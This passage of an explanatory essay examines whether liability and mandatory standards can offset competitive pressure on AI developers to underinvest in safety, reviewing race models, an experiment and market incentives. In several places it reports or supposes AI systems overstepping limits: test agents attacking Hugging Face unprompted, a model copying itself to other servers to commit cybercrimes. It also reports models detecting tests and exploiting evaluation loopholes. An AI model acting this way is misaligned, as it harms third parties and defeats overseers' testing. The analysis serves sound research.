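# Legal Backstops for AI Safety Under Competitive Pressure to Build Larger Models

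## What is a legal backstop, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A legal backstop is a rule with legal force that still gives a company reason to take care when market incentives and voluntary promises do not. It may be liability, under which a company pays for harm it has caused. It may also be a safety standard in a statute, or a limit that binds every competing developer at once. In artificial intelligence (AI), the case for such a backstop rests on an argument about competition:

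1. A company that builds a more capable AI model before its rivals gains a great deal by it.
2. Safety work takes time, money, staff and computing power that the company could otherwise spend on arriving first.
3. Much of the harm an unsafe model may do falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers.
4. Each company therefore spends less on safety than all of them, and the public, would prefer, unless law changes the incentives.

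The last line follows from the others only if we also assume that nothing besides law closes the gap. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks that customers close it. In September 2026, he argued that companies have no incentive to release unsafe products because their customers would leave, according to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps*. Economists have long accepted a version of this argument. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this works only if customers know how safe the product is, prefer the safer one, and act on that preference. Few buyers of an AI system can judge its safety, and the people it harms may not be customers at all.

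Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class competition as an amplifier of AI risk rather than a separate danger like misuse or malfunction. They argue that it makes every other kind of AI risk more likely and more severe because it pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them properly.

### What frontier developers do

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how such models are built. A developer first collects and cleans an immense body of text, images and other data. It then pre-trains the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions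 of internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Afterwards the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer, connects it to tools such as web search, and releases it.

More computing power lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which over the past decade has tended to make models more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. By early 2026 a single frontier training run cost roughly $500 million in computing alone.

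In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as mostly training one very large predictor and then harnessing the intelligence that results. OpenAI scores the predictor by its log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word-fragment that actually came next in a text it had not seen. A lower score means better prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the scores. GPT-3.5, the model under the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear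 at which score. A developer that pays for a bigger training run can therefore expect a better predictor without knowing which abilities will come with it.

Models can improve without getting larger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's prediction score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in that time came from training after pre-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. Prediction began to improve again with GPT-5.3. When people talk about a competition to build larger models, "larger" partly means "more capable".

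Some safety work aims to improve robustness, which is how reliably a model behaves as intended under unusual inputs, attack or new conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can still comply when someone rephrases the same request in the past tense.

Interpretability is the ability to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In a model that recognises images, a researcher may find that the early layers respond to edges and the later ones to whole faces. But when a language model gives a false answer, researchers often cannot trace how the question led to it, because the model spreads what it has learned across many parameters. Bengio and colleagues note that poor interpretability makes it harder to design testing standards and to assign liability once an AI system has caused harm.

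### Externalities, liability and standards

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the firm whose choice causes it. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A crash could have injured the people in the car as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase.

An example involving AI came in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a third party without being asked to. The target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

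The forms of liability are easiest to tell apart in an accident where a car's brake fails and the car hits a pedestrian.

Under negligence, the manufacturer owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. The pedestrian has to show what a careful manufacturer would have done differently.

Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays whether or not it took reasonable care, but the pedestrian must still prove that the brake caused the injury.

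Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. It draws on both strict liability and negligence. In the United States, courts commonly apply strict liability to a part that was faulty when it left the factory. A claim that the whole design was unsafe often depends on whether a reasonable safer design existed, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took care.

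A mandatory standard is a safety duty that a legislature or regulator sets before any harm occurs and enforces through penalties or orders. One example is a rule that every new car must be able to stop within a certain distance, which the regulator can enforce before anyone gets hurt. Toys are also subject to such rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in October 2026 that the toys he buys for the children at home face more regulation than the AI systems he works on, according to The Standard's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*.

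Liability applies after harm occurs, so it affects what a company does beforehand only through the company's expectation of having to pay. The strength of that effect depends on details that economists who study liability try to work out. A mandatory standard applies before harm occurs and does not require a victim to sue.

Askell and colleagues think the difference in timing could matter a great deal for AI. Courts can hold a company responsible for an accident only if the accident is not catastrophic, the law has kept up with the technology, and the judgment can be enforced. If AI advances in sudden leaps, or merely very fast, they suspect that measures taken in advance will do more than lawsuits. But a regulator who cannot tell how risky a model is may set the standard too strictly or too loosely, and models are currently hard enough to interpret that this mistake is likely.

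### Where the argument comes from

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they published their paper, begin with a company that is certain to be first. It will invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make the investment worthwhile. If the company has rivals, and all of them prefer first place to second and second to third, speed becomes more valuable, so each company shifts some resources from safety to speed. When one company does this, its expected place in the race improves and the others' get worse, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. If they all cut, they finish in much the same order as if none had, but with riskier systems.

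Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because every company would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it does better by defecting. In the extreme case, the companies cut safety so far that winning is barely worth anything. Askell and colleagues credit the "race to the bottom" idea to a 2016 paper by Armstrong and others. Economists have since built so many formal models of it that Gan (2026) calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

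A collective action problem among companies does not always justify intervention. In a price war, every seller would like the others to stop cutting prices, but customers benefit because they continue. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent sellers from agreeing to stop. Similarly, AI companies' dislike of the pace of their own race does not by itself justify a law to slow it. On this account, safety differs from prices because much of the harm from cutting back on it falls on outsiders.

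The race and the externality are separate problems, but the four-line argument treats them as one. A monopolist with no rival would still have too little reason to protect people who are not its customers. Companies in a close race may neglect even harms they would have to pay for themselves, if the reward for finishing first is large enough. A rule that makes developers pay for harm to outsiders addresses the externality directly. It doesn't change the reward for finishing first, but large enough damages make it less tempting to pursue that reward carelessly.

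Much depends on how large an advantage a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be small. A company that enters later can build on the leader's research and act with better information about the market and its rules, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of the pioneer. Their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way may help make it true.

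They then ask why drug companies, which also benefit from getting to market quickly, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that companies in older industries bear more of the cost of a safety failure themselves. Government regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. If that is right, AI companies differ because those forces are still weak in their industry, not because the companies are unusually reckless.

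The case for a legal backstop depends mostly on this answer, which is a conjecture. Askell and colleagues call it the most plausible explanation but don't test it. They mention other explanations in a footnote, such as that the best strategy in a technology race may be not to seek a strong lead at all, or that some unidentified factor may make skimping on safety unattractive. Either might also be true of AI, in which case the need for a backstop would be much smaller than it looks. The answer also groups four forces together without showing which of them keeps drug companies careful. A legislature would want to know this when choosing between stricter liability and something like drug approval.

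### Three claims to test

People who call for a legal backstop usually claim that competition weakens safety incentives, that law can restore them, and that law has done so. Each of these claims can be true without the next. Competition might do damage that no workable law can repair, or good laws might be possible but legislatures might pass poor ones.

Developers largely concede that competition weakens the incentives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but argues that a company with good practices can also lead its rivals to improve, since they compete with it for staff and customers. This admission proves little on its own, because an executive whose company is asking for rules has an interest in their content. Karpf's agreement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is stronger evidence, because Karpf's main point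 is that nobody should trust Amodei to set the pace.

In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), by contrast, competition generally raises safety investment. But the competitors in the paper are businesses that buy access to an AI model and bear safety-related costs themselves, which gives the provider a reason to sell them a safer one. Rival developers whose models may harm strangers are in a quite different situation.

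Whether law can restore the incentives depends on what the law requires. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include audits and a government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the reason for making them binding: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups cannot. Both arguments could be right, because a rule might slow the race and also protect whoever is ahead in it.

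The claim that law has already changed what developers do requires evidence that a developer delayed a model, paid for more testing or dropped a feature because of the law. The existence of a statute or lawsuit is not enough. Causation is hard to establish because companies sometimes do these things without legal pressure. By VandeHei and Allen's account, Anthropic recently put off pre-training its next model for six weeks, at a time when the companies' calls for regulation had produced no new laws. If Congress had passed a statute that autumn, the same delay would have looked like an effect of the statute.

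## Why would competition lead AI firms to spend too little on safety?

The claim that competition weakens safety incentives rests largely on mathematical models, because researchers have no AI industry without competition to compare with the real one. These models can show the conditions under which a company would take a risk that it fears itself, and which changes to the competition would stop it from doing so, but they cannot show that real companies spend too little on safety.

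### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that many later papers start from. Several teams compete to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

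A team receives 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When the maximum capability *μ* is high, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and each extra win is worth 0.9 to it, for a gain of 0.009. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, for a loss of 0.005. Because the gain exceeds the loss, the rival makes the same cut, and both teams continue to benefit from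 further cuts until they reach a safety level of 0.5. Disaster then follows half the time, and each team has a 25 percent chance of building a working AI, compared with 50 percent if both had taken full precautions.

With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that number exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. For *μ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

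| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger here because each team becomes less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

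Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry among more firms increases the danger. In their model, firms split scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the industry's fixed resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

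The table also shows, less intuitively, that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see the size of its lead and takes only as many precautions as that lead allows, which is almost none if a rival is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues' model includes only the competing teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster would hit every team equally, including the winner. The teams neglect safety even though they would lose everything themselves, and harm to third parties would make the problem worse.

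### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their precautions once. Real developers release one AI model after another and can react when a rival speeds up or slows down, which gives them a chance to restrain each other.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic similarly said they favoured a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

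If each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped, neither races beyond a definite point. If they learn too slowly, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens if each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow the firms to pause and resume development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the leading model gets ahead of it. When the hazard is low, racing is the only stable outcome in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety. When it is high, they no longer both race at full speed. So competition need not produce a reckless race, even without a law. But these firms consider only their own lost profits, so a hazard too low to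 restrain them could still be much higher than the public would accept.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm is more tempted to abandon mutual restraint if it can build a lead before its rival notices. Openness therefore helps, whereas it usually hurts in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check whether a rival is returning their restraint. In an industry with frequent releases, checking on rivals seems at least as relevant as judging how much risk to take.

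### What a month of delay is worth

Unlike these models, Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* measures the race in months. It follows three AI companies ("labs") through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. If the first share is 50 percent, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

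Keeping a model of a given capability in use carries some risk every month, and each step to a stronger model adds risk because its properties are unknown. Safety research reduces both risks. A year of it at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Delaying the next model gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also prolongs the labs' exposure to the models they already have.

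Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. At the racing pace, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, so if all three labs took a month longer, the hazard would fall by about 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to roughly 73 percent.

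Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the only cost to the labs of slowing down is that their profits arrive later. Gan puts this cost at 0.25 percent a month. The labs should therefore keep slowing down until another month of delay removes a hazard of only 0.25 percent.

A lab in a race has two further reasons to refuse.

One reason is that labs compete for commercial leadership, which makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level. Arriving a month earlier is therefore worth another 2.5 percent to the lab, which brings its private gain from that month to 2.75 percent.

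The other is that all three labs share the hazard. When one lab slows by a month and its rivals do not, the industry's hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three slowed. Every lab benefits from that reduction, but the lab that slowed counts only its own benefit. It will accept the delay only if a month is worth about 8.3 percent (three times 2.75 percent), which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

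Here is what happens when Gan removes the two forces separately and then together. The 37 months in the second row follow from his formula for arrival dates:

| Case | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the full hazard it adds, but the prize remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
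| Speed no longer affects the prize, but the shared hazard remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| A common rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The takeoff period still ends after 69 months because computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold by then. Assuming that much growth is a weak point, since developers buy chips partly to train new models and might buy far fewer if a rule limited research to such a small share.

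Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent would further reduce the probability of catastrophe under a common rule, to 4.1 percent. The same increase does much less in a race, where the labs respond by putting 75 percent of their computing power into capability research and the probability remains 53.6 percent.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize accounts for 91 percent of that reduction if Gan does it first, but 39 percent if he first makes each lab count the full hazard it adds. The average is 65 percent.

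The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of delay needs three times as much reason to slow down, and this tripling also applies to the prize. A law that made each lab liable for the whole hazard it adds, but left the prize unchanged, would correspond to the 33 percent row of the table, which is much safer than the race but far more dangerous than the common rule.

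These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example puts the probability of catastrophe at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan used that figure to set how effective safety research is in his model. He assumed or fitted the other inputs, including the strength of the contest, which he chose so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their computing power into research. The model therefore calculates how strong the contest must be for labs to race that fast, and does not predict how fast they will race.

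The results are very different when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. A common rule then lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is the first change made and 20 percent if it is the second. The average is 44 percent, so the shared hazard now accounts for more of the danger than the prize does.

If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, the prize is not needed to explain why labs exceed a 50 percent research share, because discounting and the shared hazard are enough even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of only 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes that a full-speed takeoff is already happening. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much higher the figure should be. Across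 his cases, the conclusion that separate labs go faster than they would jointly choose is more robust than any particular estimate of how much of the effect is due to the prize.

Even the common rule maximises only the labs' joint profits, not the public's welfare. It leaves out both the harm to everyone else and the benefits customers would get from having better models sooner. Gan also fixes the safety budget in advance, so the labs in his model do too little for safety by leaving too little time for it.

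### Restraint, openness and audits

In Gan's model, one careful lab achieves little. If it cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three labs. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, rivals would respond to a small amount of restraint by speeding up.

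Removing a competitor can reduce the risk substantially. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four or five would put in the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent probability. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If each extra lab instead adds its own hazard, each may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

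The race would also end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would weigh the full hazard against its own impatience. The labs would settle on the same pace as under a common rule. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some results to themselves, either of which restarts the race, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model omits.

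Under a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it does not change how much each lab gains from speed. Audits could still lower the risk by making safety work more productive, but Gan calculates that racing labs would offset 26 to 34 percent of that improvement by going faster. He does not model how well the audits would work.

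### What people do in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company developing a technology in a simplified race. Their analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end received 100 units of experimental money, which was split if the players tied.

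The more often players chose the unsafe option, the higher their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Someone who chose it in half the rounds faced half the maximum risk. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, and a setback meant losing everything they had earned.

A player can expect to earn more by making one unsafe choice against a rival who always plays safe. In a nine-round race, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins outright. Even under the 90 percent cap, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units.

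Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, but people did not. The researchers also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, to predict their choices, but it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed significantly from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One figure caption reports more unsafe choices under the higher caps, while the regressions point to fewer.

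The findings in the title come from analyses that the researchers devised after these predictions failed. The clearest finding is that players tended to imitate their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, in a regression that controlled for the player's own last choice and position in the race.

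The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both sides had just played safe, players who were behind took more risk than players who were ahead. This difference was statistically significant only when the regression included each player's first-round choice. In a simpler regression, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are only associations, because every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

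More importantly, the experiment cannot show that competition made people less careful, because it had no comparison group that developed the technology without a rival. It also left out harm to third parties, because only the players could suffer a setback. It does suggest that unsafe behaviour can spread from one competitor to another, and that raising an already high personal risk may do little to stop it.

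### When competition pays for safety

Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a result that seems to contradict the race models. It considers one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The model lowers their costs but sometimes makes mistakes, like giving a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The businesses are fined or lose reputation when these accidents happen. Both the provider and the businesses can make accidents rarer by paying for more safety training.

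Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. It counts these customers as a gain, although they only move from one agency to another within the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with three agencies offering fairly close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth about 1.7 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the industry.

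More competitors do not always bring more safety. Tsoy compares what the businesses do with what they would do if they coordinated to maximise industry profit. As the number of businesses grows, each earns less and has less reason to invest, but the provider invests more when it has more customers for the same improvement.

In both Tsoy's model and Gan's, firms want to take business from rivals. Gan's labs do this by arriving early, and safety takes time, whereas Tsoy's businesses do it by lowering their costs, which safety helps them do. Three assumptions in Tsoy's model produce the difference. First, the businesses bear the cost of accidents themselves. Second, accidents are minor and frequent enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, and Tsoy explicitly sets catastrophic risks aside. Third, there is no prize for being first, because the language model gives each business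 a cost advantage too small to drive the others out of the market.

A frontier developer also differs from the travel agencies because it is the provider, and Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety. A safer model is worth more to every business that uses it, but the provider has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of that value. The businesses would be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they can't do so because each negotiates separately.

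Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. This suggests that rivalry between developers might be harmless when switching costs discourage customers from changing providers and there is no race to release a better model first. Gan's contest would also put little pressure on safety spending under those conditions.

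## Which safety work does competition reward, and which does it neglect?

Tsoy's travel agencies pay for safety because they lose money when the AI they use makes a mistake. People outside the market cannot put that kind of pressure on a company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses this difference to work out which accidents AI companies already have a commercial reason to prevent. He sorts accidents by victim and by size, and counts an accident as large if it is sudden, rare and costs more than $100 million. His examples from AI are:

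| | Customers are harmed | Third parties are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A customer follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | An AI coding agent puts a bug into a company's core platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

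In some of the economic models that Trout reviews, the risk of losing customers partly or wholly replaces liability as an incentive for safety when the victims are customers. Bystanders aren't customers a company could lose, so most of the incentive to protect them has to come from liability.

According to Trout, competition does not make companies careless towards bystanders in the simplest models, provided liability is in force. Companies take too little care when safety research has high upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, or when they expect better returns from other spending. Evidence from pollution is mixed. Farber and Martin found in 1986 that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but Simon and Prince later contradicted them.

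Preventing a rare disaster also brings less commercial reward. The disaster might never have happened anyway, the company has no better product to show for its work, and the benefit may come long after the race is over. Many AI start-ups lose money and depend on investors who expect fast growth. Trout thinks their managers worry more about falling behind than about a lawsuit over an unlikely catastrophe. He draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric, in which firms that mainly fear failing for lack of profit take less care than firms that mainly fear a ruinous court judgment.

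### Robustness: factual errors and misuse

Robustness work addresses failures that customers see every day and others they may never see. Hallucinations, in which a model presents invented facts as true, are among the visible ones. Public benchmarks compare models on them, and they discourage banks and other cautious buyers from relying on AI. Trout therefore expects developers to work hard on hallucinations, although he suspects they go back to building larger models whenever progress stalls.

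The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Small differences would mean little because the models did not all run at the same effort setting, but the differences here are large.

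Google's results show that a leading developer can lower the rate, but an OpenAI model reached second place on a general ranking without doing so. Competition rewards work on visible failures only as far as customers mind them, and customers may care more about other abilities or prefer a model that attempts an answer. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest, which gives about 24 wrong answers. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest, which gives about 7. A customer who can check the answers might still choose the first model.

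The market is less likely to reward resistance to misuse. A safeguard that stops a criminal from getting help with a cyberattack makes the product worse for that customer, and the victim it protects is usually someone else. If Trout is right, we should expect companies to neglect such safeguards.

Developers don't entirely neglect work to prevent misuse. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies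 added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Reputation may explain some of this. Trout points out that a disaster caused by one developer would damage trust in all of them. That gives every developer some reason to prevent misuse, but also a reason to leave the expense to others, because a careless company bears only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

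### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it can do serious harm, such as planning an attack on a computer network. These tests have little commercial appeal because a reassuring result doesn't improve the product, while an alarming one may delay the release and mostly benefits the public.

Trout's evidence of neglect includes press reports that leading developers rushed these tests or ran them only after release. More recently, OpenAI disbanded the "preparedness" team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on the Financial Times. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. But senior staff in other teams took over areas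 such as biological and cyber risks, so the disbanding does not show that OpenAI now tests less.

Tests can also become less informative even when developers put as much effort into them. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer with no competitors would have the same problem, though it could spend more time solving it.

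Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more or much more. When the question listed biased AI decisions among the examples of safety research, the combined share stayed about the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This inference is weak because researchers may have thought bias less important rather than better funded, and their opinions do not measure what companies spend.

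### Interpretability after the turn to quick results

Few customers would pay more for a chatbot because its maker can trace how it reached an answer, so competition might lead companies to cut interpretability research first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept funding it, but both have changed which kinds of interpretability work they fund.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a neural network works, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

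We would expect a shorter time horizon from Trout's argument, but Lindsey gives other reasons for it. Researchers have struggled to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but are having more success translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic also needs to understand why its models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems.

The history of interpretability research supports the point about difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, then had early success in 2023 with combinations of neurons. But methods that worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the same model reported different results. For practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally worked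 no better than simpler methods. A company without rivals might well have given up on them too.

Competition may still make long-term safety research less useful by speeding up model development. If models change greatly within a year or two, research that takes five years will finish too late to help with them, even if the company is willing to wait. A slower race would make more long-term research worth doing.

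The new methods require substantial technical work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity matches the original.

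Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in writing. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. But training does not directly reward a description for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

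### Findings that rivals can copy

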